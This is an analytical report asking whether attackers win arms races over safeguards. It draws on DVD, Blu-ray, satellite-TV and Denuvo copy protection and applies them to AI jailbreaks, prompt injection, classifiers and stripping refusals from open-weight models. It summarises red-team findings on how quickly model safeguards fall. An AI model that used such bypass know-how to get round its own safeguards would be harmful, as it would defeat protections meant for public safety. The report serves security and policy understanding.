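# Do attacker-defender arms races over AI safeguards favor circumvention over the long run?

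## The claim that every safeguard can be bypassed, and how to test it

A safeguard is a technical or legal measure meant to stop people from using something in a forbidden way. Film studios encrypt discs to prevent copying, console makers restrict their machines to approved games, governments filter the internet, and AI companies train their models to refuse help with weapons. In this report, a defender is anyone who maintains a safeguard, and an attacker is anyone who tries to get past it. Neither term implies approval, since a state censor is a defender and a reader who gets past the censor to a banned newspaper is an attacker. People call these contests arms races because the same cycle tends to repeat over years: an attacker finds a way through, the defender repairs or replaces the safeguard, and the search starts again.

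Many people who work on security believe that attackers win arms races with defenders in the long run, however much the defenders spend. Some of the best-known statements of this belief date from the early 2000s and concern digital rights management (DRM), the technology that restricts copying or use of films, games and other media. Nearly the same belief now appears in arguments about AI.

### From copy protection to AI

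In *The Futility of Digital Copy Prevention*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001) compared making digital files uncopyable to making water not wet. His argument depended less on how weak any particular lock is than on what happens after someone breaks one. A safe that keeps out 99.9% of burglars is good, because burglars skilled enough to open it will rarely try. But a copy lock that stops 99.9% of hackers is useless, because the one in a thousand who can break it can write the method into a program for everyone else to download. Schneier thought laws against such programs would not help much either, because they stop at national borders.

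Cory Doctorow, a novelist who then worked for the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, gave a different reason in *Microsoft Research DRM talk* (2004). He pointed out that ordinary encryption protects a sender and a recipient from a third party who lacks the key, but with a DVD, the recipient is the attacker. The studio has to give the buyer the scrambled film, the method for unscrambling it and the key, or the disc will not play. Doctorow concluded that DRM systems fall "in minutes, sometimes days. Rarely, months." In *Copy Protection Technology Is Doomed* (2001), the computer scientist Dan Wallach argued that people had defeated every earlier system for restricting copying, and he saw no reason for the next one to fare better.

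Nearly 25 years after the essay on copying, Schneier and Barath Raghavan argued in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) that general safeguards are impossible with today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers can block a particular trick once somebody discovers it, they wrote, but the supply of undiscovered tricks is endless. They left open whether researchers could build another kind of model that resists such attacks. In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) predicted that attackers will keep winning until defenders design models for security from the start, because a new defence currently takes far more resources than a new attack.

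### Four claims inside one

These writers are not all asserting the same thing. "Any safeguard can be bypassed" may mean any of the following:

- **Existence claim:** for every safeguard, some way past it exists.
- **Timing claim:** attackers break safeguards while what they protect still matters.
- **Cost claim:** getting past safeguards becomes cheaper over the years, even as defenders spend more.
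- **Reach claim:** once a way past exists, most people who want it can use it.

Wallach's argument is mostly about existence. Schneier's 2001 essay depends on both existence and reach, and Doctorow adds timing. Williams-King and colleagues describe an imbalance of resources, which is close to the cost claim, but their point is about what attack costs relative to defence today, while the cost claim is about a trend.

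The claims about existence, timing, cost and reach can each be true while the others are false. Suppose every game on sale has a flaw in its copy protection, but hackers find it only after the game has stopped selling, need longer for each new title than for the last, and end up with a method so difficult that hardly anyone uses it. Then only the existence claim holds. Only the timing claim holds if most safeguards are broken in their first week, but a few have no flaw, each break costs more than the one before, and the breaks work only for people who can solder. Only the cost claim holds if the price of an attack falls every year, say from a billion dollars to a hundred million, but a few safeguards have no flaw at any price and the few attackers who can pay get in only after the secret is no longer useful. Only the reach claim holds if breaks are rare, late and increasingly expensive, but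 the few successful attackers post the results on a download site, where almost anyone can get them.

Taken literally, "attackers break every safeguard in time" implies the existence claim, because attackers can break a safeguard only if a way past it exists. But the claims about timing, cost and reach are more useful as statements about what usually happens, and most people seem to intend them that way.

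Specialists accept some of these claims and reject others. Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a proof that some prompt will always defeat any finite set of rules for an AI system. Yet in NIST's announcement of the proof (2026), he says defenders should aim to make new bypasses too expensive for attackers, which assumes that defenders can raise the cost. There is some sign that they can. Experts bypassed the safeguards of every model they tested for the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but one model took them ten minutes and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours.

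A cheap, public bypass can fail to reach someone who wants it, at least for a while. In his talk, Doctorow described a mother of three he knew who wanted to copy a *Toy Story* DVD to videotape so that her children would not ruin the disc. Macrovision, an anti-copying system in the players and recorders of the time, spoiled the tape. A gadget costing about $10 would have solved the problem, but she had never heard of it. Doctorow told the story to show that DRM punishes honest people, and he expected her to turn to file-sharing sooner or later.

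*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, by Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft, assumes that some users will break any copy protection and focuses on how quickly the copies would then spread. Its "darknet" is the whole set of ways people share files, from swapped discs to file-sharing programs. Even sophisticated protection would be ineffective if copies reached every interested person instantly, while weak protection would work very well if people shared only within small, isolated circles of friends. Most real cases lie somewhere between, and there the speed of sharing may matter more than the design of the protection.

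### Reusable breaks, repairs and the kinds of AI model

Schneier feared a reusable break, a bypass that, once found, works for everyone on every copy of the system. Biddle and colleagues called this property "break once, break everywhere", and their standard example was the scrambling system on DVDs. Bypassing the copy protection on the first Sony PlayStation, by contrast, took separate work for each console. According to Wallach, anyone could download the code for a chip that defeated the protection for free, but somebody still had to solder the chip in. Owners who could not do this themselves could send the machine away and pay a small fee.

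The defender's counterpart is renewability, the ability to repair or replace a broken safeguard. The first reusable break is permanent if the defender lacks this ability, but otherwise it may last only until the next update, though the repair can be expensive or slow. Wallach discussed one scheme in which new films would not play on any player model that hackers had compromised. It would also have disabled innocent customers' players, which the vendor would have had to replace. Schneier described a slower kind of failure in the same newsletter as the copying essay. Microsoft had issued a repair for a flaw in its web server software before anyone published a tool to exploit it, but attackers still broke into more and more servers because many administrators never installed the repair.

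For AI, renewability depends mainly on who holds the model, which is a large file of numbers called parameters or "weights". A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, where users send requests and get answers but never hold the file. The developer can therefore change the model for all users at once. Anyone can download, run and alter the file of an open-weight model. As the UK AI Security Institute notes, the developer of such a model cannot repair the copies that other people hold, and those people can cheaply train away the model's refusals.

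A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology, so the attacker doesn't need a new technique for each question. It is the closest thing in AI to a reusable break. Developers of hosted models often add classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check the model's inputs or outputs and block what looks dangerous. Classifiers also block some harmless uses by mistake, and these errors are called false positives. A developer could stop all jailbreaks by refusing every request, but AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025) notes that a model that blocks too much becomes almost useless to many of its users. The number of attacks a safeguard stops therefore means little unless we also know how many ordinary users it blocks.

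Developers may also fail to repair a safeguard even when they can. The research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### How much did the safeguard protect?

The timing claim needs a number, because "while it still matters" could mean a week or a decade. A simple measure of success is the share of total value protected before the first break. Call the time between release and the first practical break the protected window, *T*, and let *v(t)* be the value at stake at time *t* after release. Then:

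share protected = (sum of *v(t)* from release to *T*) ÷ (sum of *v(t)* over the whole life of the thing protected)

A game whose sales halve every month earns half of its total revenue in the first month, a quarter in the second and an eighth in the third. If hackers break its protection at the end of month 3, the publisher has already collected 87.5% of the total. For a break after *T* months, the share is 1 − (1/2)^*T*. If the same attacker broke the same protection at the end of month 3 on something whose value stays constant for 60 months and then ends, only 3/60, or 5%, of the value would have been protected.

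| First break at the end of | Value halves every month | Value constant for 60 months |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 50% | 1.7% |
| Month 3 | 87.5% | 5% |
| Month 6 | 98.4% | 10% |
| Month 12 | 99.98% | 20% |

The safeguard would have to hold for 52.5 months to protect 87.5% of the constant value, but the publisher of the fast-fading game has almost no reason to pay for protection after the first six months.

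The measure can understate what defenders keep, because it counts everything after the first break as lost. Suppose that in the constant case the bypass is awkward and only a tenth of the remaining value is lost. The defender then keeps the first 5% plus nine tenths of the other 95%, or 90.5% in total. A quick repair would have a similar effect. The measure is also hard to apply because nobody observes *v(t)* directly, so what a publisher would have earned without the break is always an estimate, and often the publisher's own.

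### Many small harms and one large one

This arithmetic assumes that the total loss is the sum of the losses from each circumvention, which is roughly true of piracy. If a thousand people want to copy a film and the defender stops nine hundred, about nine tenths of the loss disappears. Such a defender can tolerate the existence claim being true, and even the timing claim, as long as reach stays low.

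The situation is different where one successful attacker could cause mass harm, for example by using an AI model's help to make a biological weapon. Suppose a thousand people try independently and the safeguard has a 99.9% chance of stopping each of them, the figure for Schneier's safe. On average, one gets through. For a film studio, that is one lost sale in a thousand. If that person could kill a great many people, the important figure is the chance that at least one attacker succeeds, which is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A safeguard that stops 99.99% lowers that chance to about 10%. Better safeguards therefore still help a lot, but the fact that most people who want the bypass cannot use it offers little reassurance.

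*Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) repeats an old rule of computer security that attackers need to succeed only once, while defenders must succeed continuously. The rule also applies to piracy when a method of breaking copy protection can be reused, but that method has to spread before it does much damage, whereas a single success can cause mass harm without spreading.

The 63% figure is an illustration, not a forecast, and could overstate or understate the danger. Attackers share methods, so their attempts are not really independent. Getting past a model's safeguards is also only one step towards a weapon. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that getting an answer from a model does not show that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it.

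When an attacker needs only one success, the available model with the weakest safeguards matters more than the average one. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that two of four leading models withstood its tests, while the other two were each broken for under $300. An attacker can choose either of those two. AI Frontiers similarly argues that a single unsafe open-weight model might be enough for widespread harm. The argument holds only if the less protected model is capable enough to be useful to the attacker.

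Engineers who cannot tolerate a single failure work to a higher standard, but this is expensive. Williams-King and colleagues cite NASA, which spent about $30 million a year, or $75 per line, on a 400,000-line program to reach 0.01 bugs per thousand lines, compared with 15 to 50 in ordinary professional software.

Delay can still be useful, even against a catastrophic risk. The UK AI Security Institute describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders know of or expect a dangerous capability and when malicious people can easily use it. Governments and companies can use that time to strengthen rules and prepare society, so the value of the delay depends on what they do with it.

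### Choosing cases, and what the record leaves out

A fair test of the four claims needs contests that lasted long enough for both sides to adapt, with records of dates, prices or numbers of users. It also needs to include both barriers that held and barriers that failed. Copy protection on films, pay television and PC games meets these conditions fairly well, as do game consoles and internet censorship in China, Russia and Iran. The record for AI is much shorter and covers jailbreaks of hosted models, the alteration of open-weight models, and export controls on AI chips. Those export controls are a type of compute control, a rule or technical measure that limits who can obtain or use the chips that train and run AI. All these cases are useful because they are well documented or close to the question, but they are not a random sample, so the proportion that failed is not an estimate of how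 often safeguards fail in general.

Failures are over-represented in any collection of famous cases because a safeguard that keeps working doesn't make the news. Academic incentives add to this bias. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that attack papers keep their prestige even after the attack is out of date, because readers treat a new vulnerability as a discovery about the system but see a defence as a temporary fix. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, warns that models may remain vulnerable if work on attacks keeps outpacing work on defences. That may well be right, but the same imbalance also leads to more breaks being published. Counts of attacks can also mislead, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a rise in observed cyberattacks could come from AI assistance or merely from better detection.

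Other gaps in the record make safeguards look stronger than they are. A safeguard's survival proves little if nobody seriously attacked it. Biddle and colleagues observed that the DRM systems of their day typically lasted months to years, but that the material they protected was of minimal interest and also available without protection. The one system that protected something valuable, the DVD's, was broken soon after home computers and networks could handle video. Some breaks also stay secret, because attackers have good reason to keep a private way in to themselves and the law can silence researchers who would publish. Doctorow recounts how the recording industry threatened to sue the Princeton professor Ed Felten over a paper on flaws in a music watermark. A long period without a known break is good evidence of a safeguard's strength only if skilled people wanted to get in, tried, and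 had no strong reason to hide their success.

The choice of systems can also bias the result. The UK AI Security Institute found that progress in AI safeguards looks rapid or very limited depending on the models and kinds of misuse measured. Its seven-hour result came from testing safeguards against biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, and its testers often found jailbreaks much more easily in other areas.

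## Copy protection for films and pay television

Nobody can change a DVD after it leaves the factory, and this limit shaped the first large contest over film copying. Later systems gave studios and broadcasters more power to respond when someone broke the protection. New Blu-ray discs could lock out players whose keys had leaked. A satellite operator could send new instructions to its receivers or mail every customer a new card. A streaming service can check the viewer's device at each playback. If being able to update protection were enough for defenders to win, films and television would be much harder to pirate now than in 1999.

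### DVDs and the 1999 break

Film companies began selling DVDs in late 1996. The discs used the Content Scramble System (CSS), which encrypted the film and gave each licensed player manufacturer a secret key for unlocking it. A CSS key was only 40 bits long, so there were about 1.1 trillion possible keys, and a computer that tested a million a second could try them all in under 13 days. Flaws in the cipher made the search much faster. In October 1999, about three years after DVDs went on sale, programmers who had found a badly hidden key in one software player released DeCSS, a program that saved an unscrambled copy of the film.

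Studios could partly repair CSS by leaving a leaked player key off future discs, so that players with that key could not play them. But analysts soon recovered many of the other makers' keys, and dropping all of them would have left honest customers unable to play new films on their existing players. DeCSS would also have kept working on every disc already sold. Biddle and colleagues describe the code spreading through websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts, although US law in principle made it a crime to develop such a tool.

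The DVD business did very well despite this. Studios sold most of their DVDs after CSS was broken in 1999, so CSS would rate as a near-total failure on a measure that counts everything after the first break as lost. Yet three years after the break, Biddle and colleagues wrote that DVDs had "succeeded beyond the wildest expectations of the industry". Copying a film took a computer, a lot of disk space and some patience, while renting one cost a few dollars.

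### How Blu-ray locks out a leaked player

Blu-ray discs and their short-lived rival, HD DVD, went on sale in 2006 with the Advanced Access Content System (AACS). *Advanced Access Content System* (2019), the specification from the licensing body AACS LA, sets the key length at 128 bits. The computer that needed 13 days for CSS would need about 10^25 years for AACS, so attackers had to extract keys from players instead. The designers expected attackers to succeed sometimes and included a way to revoke individual players.

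Revocation is difficult because a disc player may never go online. It has only its factory-installed keys and whatever is on the disc. The disc must therefore let every permitted player work out the film's key while preventing all revoked players from doing so, even if their owners pool everything they have. *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2001) sets out the method that AACS uses.

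The scheme treats each player as a leaf at the bottom of a tree that splits in two at each level. Any branching point and any lower point beneath it define a group, which contains all the players under the upper point except those under the lower one. Each group has its own key. To prepare a disc, the licensing body picks groups that together contain every permitted player and no revoked one. It encrypts the disc's key once for each of these groups and stores the results in a header on the disc. A permitted player finds its group's entry and decrypts it, but a revoked player belongs to none of the chosen groups and so cannot decrypt any entry.

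With eight players, numbered 1 to 8, the tree splits them into 1–4 and 5–8, then into pairs, then into single players. If only player 3's keys have leaked, the header needs one entry, for everyone except 3. If player 1's keys then leak too, it needs three entries, one for player 2 (the pair 1–2 except 1), one for player 4 (the pair 3–4 except 3) and one for players 5–8 (all eight except 1–4). Some other pairs of leaked players need fewer entries.

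| Revoked players | Groups in the header | Entries | Maximum (2*r* − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | all except 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | all except 1–2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 and 6 | 1–4 except 3; 5–8 except 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2; 4; 5–8 | 3 | 3 |

Each further revocation adds at most two entries, so *r* revoked players need at most 2*r* − 1 entries. The average is lower, about 1.25 entries per revocation in simulations by Naor and colleagues and 1.28 according to AACS LA. The maximum does not depend on the number of permitted players, which may be as high as a billion.

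In exchange, each player has to store more keys. A player belongs to about as many groups as there are players, too many to store a separate key for each. Naor and colleagues avoid this by generating the keys with a one-way function. Every subtree has a random secret value at its top, and anyone who has the value at one point can compute the values at all the points below it but none of those above. The key for "this subtree except the players under point *x*" comes from the value at *x*. Each player receives the values at the points just beside its own path down the tree. From these it can compute the key of every group it belongs to, but not the key of any group that leaves it out.

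In the eight-player tree, player 3 gets three values for the full tree (at 5–8, at 1–2 and at 4), two for the subtree of players 1–4 (at 1–2 and at 4) and one for the pair 3–4 (at 4). It also gets one key for discs with no revocations, which makes 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. For *N* players the total is:

keys per player = ½(log₂ *N*)² + ½ log₂ *N* + 1

AACS numbers its devices with 31 bits, enough for about two billion. For that many devices, the formula gives 497 keys per device, and doubling the number of devices would add only 32 more. Naor and colleagues compared their method with the one then in use for DVD Audio, whose discs set aside 3 megabytes for the header. In that space, the older method could revoke about 10,000 devices and theirs up to 250,000.

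### Why revocation came too late

Attackers extracted keys from software players on ordinary PCs rather than breaking the encryption. In February 2007 someone using the name Arnezami published a key that could apparently open every AACS disc released by then. *AACS* (2007), an analysis from CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton University, put much of the blame on how the licensing body ran the system. All existing discs seemed to list the same 512 keys, any one of which was enough to open them. The body could have used different sets on different discs. Attackers would then have had to publish many keys, and each one would have helped to identify the player it came from.

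Revoking the affected programs at once would have stopped paying customers from using them to play new discs. According to Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007), the licensing body instead had the makers issue free updates with new keys. The makers also had to restructure the programs, because attackers could otherwise have found the new keys by repeating their earlier analysis. Studios reportedly postponed some releases while they waited. CDRinfo, a technology news site, reported that the original plan had been to update keys every 18 months.

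The first discs that rejected the leaked keys were due in shops on 22 May 2007, about three months after the first player key appeared online. The licence agreement entitled manufacturers to 90 days' notice before a revocation. Five days before the discs were due, the Antigua-based company SlySoft updated its copying software to open them. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) concluded that SlySoft had apparently taken a key from another player some time earlier and kept it secret until the licensing body revoked the leaked ones.

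The Princeton analysts thought the attackers' reaction time mattered most, and guessed that extracting keys from the updated software would take about three weeks. Suppose attackers need 21 days to extract each new key and the defender needs 90 to revoke it. New releases then resist copying for 21 days in every 111, or 19% of the time, and each new key also decrypts the discs released during those 21 days. If attackers hold a spare key in reserve, their reaction time is zero and new releases have no protection. The licensing body could have negotiated a shorter notice period, but Princeton CITP estimated that pressing and shipping discs would still take at least several weeks, a delay that more spending on cryptography would not have shortened.

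### DirecTV's smartcards

Satellite television has a different weakness, because the operator broadcasts the same encrypted signal to everyone and relies on a smartcard in each receiver to determine which channels the customer can watch. The American operator DirecTV had trouble with reprogrammed cards almost from its launch in 1994. The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* (2001) describes the fight over DirecTV's "H" cards, which came with receivers sold between late 1996 and early 1999. Much of the hacking took place in Canada, where DirecTV had no licence to operate and selling hacked cards was not a crime.

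DirecTV could reprogram cards by satellite, and at first it broadcast software that searched for hacked code and damaged it. Hackers responded by making their cards read-only. The company then sent small pieces of data to all the cards and programmed the receivers to reject any card that lacked them, which forced hackers either to add the data by hand or to make their cards writable again. After 63 updates, the hackers realised that the pieces formed a program. On 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, DirecTV used the program to disable the hacked cards permanently. The Register reported that thousands of cards were destroyed, while the Los Angeles Business Journal said hundreds of thousands.

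DirecTV's own spokesman correctly called such attacks "a short-term solution" in the same newspaper. Soon afterwards, Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates* found websites full of advertisements for workarounds. Pirates who used a PC to imitate a card were reportedly unaffected, and hacked versions of the next card, the "HU", were already on sale.

In 2002 DirecTV began replacing every card. Next TV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again* reported that DirecTV would send more than 15 million cards to over 10 million customers within six months. Each card cost less than $10, and the total cost was "several tens of millions of dollars", or a few dollars per customer. DirecTV could then switch off the old signal, which would make every older card useless, hacked or not. In December 2004, more than two years after the replacement began, DirecTV said that nobody had hacked the current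 cards (Widescreen Review, *Satellite Television Pirate Sentenced To Seven Years By A Federal Judge*, 2004). DirecTV had an interest in saying so, but pirates had openly advertised their earlier successes, so a false claim would have been easy to expose.

This is good evidence against the cost claim, at least as a general rule. The price of hacking an H card fell sharply as the techniques became public, but those techniques did not work on the new cards, so attackers had to start again. The new cards may not account for all of DirecTV's success, since the company also pursued pirates in court. The man in the 2004 announcement had run a network of more than 100 sub-dealers, and the judge ordered him to pay $24 million in restitution. The legal campaign also affected innocent people. EFF's *DirecTV to Narrow Anti-Piracy Campaign* (2004) records the company's promise to stop suing people merely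 for possessing smartcard devices, which also had lawful uses.

DirecTV had an advantage over Blu-ray's licensing body because its customers paid mainly for current broadcasts, and a hacked card became useless once it could no longer decrypt them. A disc sold under a leaked key can always be decrypted. But DirecTV's new cards protected only against people watching without a subscription. Biddle and colleagues pointed out that any paying customer with a video-capture card, which cost about $100 in 2002, could record a programme and share it.

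### Streaming and Widevine

Streaming services have the same kind of control as a satellite operator, and they also keep a permanent library. One of the most widely used protection systems is Google's Widevine, which protects video on Android devices and in the Chrome browser. At Widevine's highest security level, the device decrypts and processes the video inside a protected area of its hardware, separate from the main operating system. At the middle level, only the cryptography happens in the protected area, and at the lowest level, ordinary software does everything. Services commonly send their best picture quality only to devices with hardware protection.

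This arrangement limits the damage from the easier kind of break. The security researcher David Buchanan announced in 2019 that he had defeated the software level, but on many services this gave access only to lower-resolution video. The hardware level is harder to attack, and a service that identifies a compromised device can stop sending it video, which takes far less time than pressing new discs.

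High-definition copies of streaming films and series still reach piracy sites, often within hours of release. A pirate group needs only one working device, and it has the same reason as SlySoft to keep its method secret. Renewability lets the service protect future releases by blocking the device once it is found, but copies already made are unaffected because they no longer contain any DRM.

### The Darknet prediction after two decades

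Biddle and colleagues predicted this outcome in 2002. They assumed that somebody will break any protection, that people will copy things that interest them if they can, and that fast connections link those people.

The assumption about fast connections was the weak one at the time. Most users still had 56-kilobit modems, which would take about 28 hours to download a 700-megabyte film. The paper therefore said that people would have to be very determined, or very short of money, to download a film they could rent for a few dollars. On a 50-megabit connection, the same file takes less than two minutes. The paper was less definite about the effect of the law, which had already shut down central servers and Napster, the first big music-sharing service. It suggested that file sharing might retreat into small groups of friends, but large public piracy sites still exist.

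The paper also argued that stronger DRM makes the legal product worse compared with a pirated file, which has no restrictions. It concluded that sellers should compete with pirates on convenience and price, and might well earn more by selling files with no protection at all.

Piracy has both fallen and risen since then. MUSO, which tracks piracy websites, counted about 300 billion visits worldwide in 2017, 130 billion in 2020, 229 billion in 2023 and 216 billion in 2024. Streaming services used DRM throughout, and it did not generally collapse or recover in step with these swings. Cheap legal streaming is a better explanation for the fall. The later rise came as studios split their films and series among more services and subscription prices rose, which would also fit the paper's argument. This is weak evidence for a causal claim, because MUSO's totals include music, software and publishing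 as well as film and television, the pandemic changed what people did at home, and a visit to a piracy site is not equivalent to a lost sale.

A dispute between the broadcaster NBC and Apple gives a cleaner test. NBC withdrew its programmes from Apple's iTunes store in December 2007, while other networks' programmes stayed. In *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers* (2010), Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues used those other programmes as a comparison and found that piracy of NBC's rose by 11.4%. NBC had made its programmes harder to buy without weakening their DRM. When they returned to iTunes in September 2008, piracy fell by a smaller, statistically insignificant amount, so some of the people who had learned to pirate may have kept doing so.

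The opposite experiment took place in music, where the major record companies dropped DRM from downloads between 2007 and 2009 but kept selling them. Laurina Zhang compared albums before and after the change in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* (2018) and found that digital sales rose by 10% on average. Less popular albums gained about 30%, while the best sellers gained nothing. That supports the paper's commercial advice for much of the catalogue, but the result may not carry over to films, which most people watch only once or twice. The big studios have never dropped DRM on a similar scale, so nobody has run the same test on films.

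Film and television companies also have a reason to keep DRM that the Darknet argument does not address. Without DRM, someone could subscribe for a month, save everything worth watching and cancel. Most subscribers would never visit a piracy site, but many might click a download button that let them keep the film. DRM can prevent that kind of copying even when pirates offer every title. PC game publishers instead use DRM to delay the first pirated copy during the weeks when a new game sells best.

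## Denuvo and the first weeks of PC game sales

Publishers such as Electronic Arts, Ubisoft, Capcom and Sony buy this delay from Denuvo, an Austrian company now owned by Irdeto, a larger security firm. Denuvo's Anti-Tamper software has protected many of the most expensive PC games since 2014. Crackers, the people who remove copy protection from software, usually announce their successes, so the dates of Denuvo's failures are fairly well known. An economist has also estimated how much an early failure costs the publisher.

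### How Denuvo protects a game

Online shops such as Steam check that a customer owns a game, but crackers can easily remove that check from an unprotected program. Denuvo is designed to make removing it difficult. When a customer first starts a protected game, the software collects details of the computer's hardware and sends them to a Denuvo server, which returns a licence for that computer only. Parts of the game need values from the licence to run correctly. If someone copies the game and its licence to another computer, the hardware doesn't match and the game won't work.

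A cracker can try to find and rewrite every part of the game that depends on the licence. Denuvo slows this down by scattering checks through the program and translating some of the game's code into instructions for a simulated processor, which are much harder for a person to follow. Antipov explains in *Почему Denuvo так сложно взломать* that a cracker who has worked out one mechanism still faces hundreds of other checks and many false trails.

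Denuvo's checks are built into each game differently, so most of the work of cracking one game has to be repeated for the next. A finished crack can therefore be reused, but only for that game.

Denuvo's restrictions also affect paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* describes limits on activations, repeated online checks, and single-player games that could stop working if Denuvo closed its servers. Many players also say Denuvo slows games down, which the company denies.

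### The record from 2014 to 2025

Denuvo's protected window has not moved steadily in either direction. The table follows the account in Tom's Hardware.

| Period | What changed | How long games lasted |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | First version | About a month |
| Up to 2017 | Improved version | About a year and a half without a break |
| 2017 | Crackers caught up | Some games fell on release day |
| 2018 | Extra layer of code scrambling | Weeks or months |
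| 2019 | Crackers defeated the new layer | Shorter again |
| 2020–2025 | Further updates; only two known active crackers | Most games stayed uncracked, and the rest fell long after release |

Denuvo's worst year before the recent trouble was 2017. That October, Schneier published a post titled *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release*. Denuvo responded to such breaks with new versions. TechPowerUp reported that when an Italian group called CPY defeated version 4.8, Denuvo already had a successor ready and quietly added it to *Marvel vs. Capcom: Infinite*, which was already on sale. Crackers then had to start again on later games and later editions of the same game.

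Between 2020 and 2025 this strategy worked very well. The few people with the skill and patience to crack Denuvo could not keep up with new games. A publisher could not be sure that its game would stay uncracked for the first month, but the odds were good.

### What an early crack costs a publisher

William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, estimated the value of this delay in *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, published in *Entertainment Computing*. According to heise online's *Games*, he analysed 86 Denuvo games released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Some were cracked almost at once, some much later and some never. Volckmann treated the timing as largely a matter of luck, so he could use the uncracked games to estimate what the cracked ones would have earned without a crack.

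WN Hub's *Study* (2024) gives the main results. A game cracked in its release week ends up earning about 20% less than it would have with Denuvo intact. The loss is about 5% if the crack arrives six weeks after release, and close to zero after twelve weeks. For a game that would have earned $50 million without a crack, the estimates imply:

| First crack | Estimated loss | Publisher's revenue |
|---|---|---|
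| Release week | $10 million | $40 million |
| Week 6 | $2.5 million | $47.5 million |
| Week 12 or later | Close to zero | About $50 million |

A simple sales curve roughly reproduces all these figures. Suppose revenue halves every three weeks and a crack takes away 20% of the remaining revenue. At week six, a quarter of the revenue remains, so a crack loses the publisher 5% of the total, or $2.5 million. At week twelve, one sixteenth remains, so the loss is 1.25%, or about $0.6 million. The first three weeks of protection are therefore worth $5 million to the publisher, the next three $2.5 million, and the six after that about $1.9 million. The simple measure of protected value, which counts all revenue after the first break as lost, would give a week-six loss of $12.5 million, five times the curve's estimate.

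Press reports often confuse the study's percentages. Heise online gave a mean of 15% and a median of 20% as the revenue lost in the first twelve weeks after release. TweakTown, which quoted Volckmann directly, shows that these figures are the share of total revenue that Denuvo *protected* across the games in the sample. If three quarters of the games stayed uncracked long enough to protect the full 20%, and the rest were cracked too early to protect any of it, the median would be 20% and the mean 15%. The separate 20% loss in WN Hub's account applies only to games cracked very early. KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* mentions a 19% loss, which is the average fall in *weekly* revenue once a crack is out. The 19% and 20% losses are consistent, because a crack in the first week affects almost every week of sales.

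The mean is more useful to a publisher deciding whether to buy Denuvo, because nobody knows in advance when a crack will come. For the $50 million game, 15% is $7.5 million, before subtracting Denuvo's fees and any sales lost to customers who dislike it.

### How far to trust the estimates

Publishers rarely release sales figures, so Volckmann used the number of new Steam reviews and the average number of active players instead. These are reasonable substitutes in that they mostly track paying customers, because people who play a pirated copy outside Steam generally cannot review it there or appear in its player counts.

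Review counts and player numbers are weaker measures of revenue. A review from someone who paid $70 counts the same as one from someone who waited for a sale and paid $20. Player numbers for a story game also fall as people finish it, even if new customers keep arriving. If an early crack changes who buys the game or how willing they are to review it, the estimate could be too high or too low. The study covers only single-player games, so it provides little evidence about online games, where the publisher's servers can refuse pirated copies.

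The assumption that luck determines how quickly a game is cracked matters even more. Volckmann's finding that price and user ratings did not explain which games were cracked quickly supports it. But Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* adds that cracking groups had to be interested in the game in the first place. If they preferred games with unusually large launches, sales of those games might have dropped faster anyway, and the study would wrongly attribute part of the drop to piracy.

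The comparison also leaves out people who refuse to buy any game with Denuvo, because every game in the sample had it. The 20% is therefore an estimate of what a crack costs a publisher, not of what the publisher gains by choosing Denuvo over no protection. The general pattern that early weeks matter much more than later ones is more credible than any exact percentage. Publishers seem to believe it too, since Capcom and others have removed Denuvo from games some time after release. Doing so saves money if, as some reports claim, the contracts include monthly charges.

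### The shared bypass of late 2025

In December 2025 a collective called MKDev published a demonstration of a way around Denuvo on the game *Persona 5 Royal* and documented how it worked. Earlier crackers had removed Denuvo from a game's code, but MKDev's method leaves it in place, so people call it a bypass rather than a crack. A hypervisor, which is software that runs underneath Windows, intercepts Denuvo's checks on the computer and returns the results needed to pass them.

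This removed much of the game-by-game work that had protected most titles. Other groups adapted the method, and the first notable result was a bypass for *Borderlands 4*. In early 2026, the protection on *Resident Evil Requiem* lasted about an hour, according to Tom's Hardware, and that on *Crimson Desert* was defeated on release day. A group called DenuvOwO became one of the main suppliers of bypasses. PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow as crackers claim all non-VR games* reported that by spring a popular piracy forum listed every non-VR Denuvo game as cracked or bypassed. Capcom's *Pragmata* was bypassed two days before its official release.

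To get bypasses this quickly, users had to weaken their own security by switching off important Windows protections and giving a stranger's program nearly complete control of the computer. Well-known distributors of pirated games at first refused to carry the bypasses. They started carrying them after later versions required fewer changes, but TweakTown's *Hypervisor-based bypasses defeat Denuvo with day-zero cracks* notes that FitGirl, one of the most popular distributors, still put a warning label on them.

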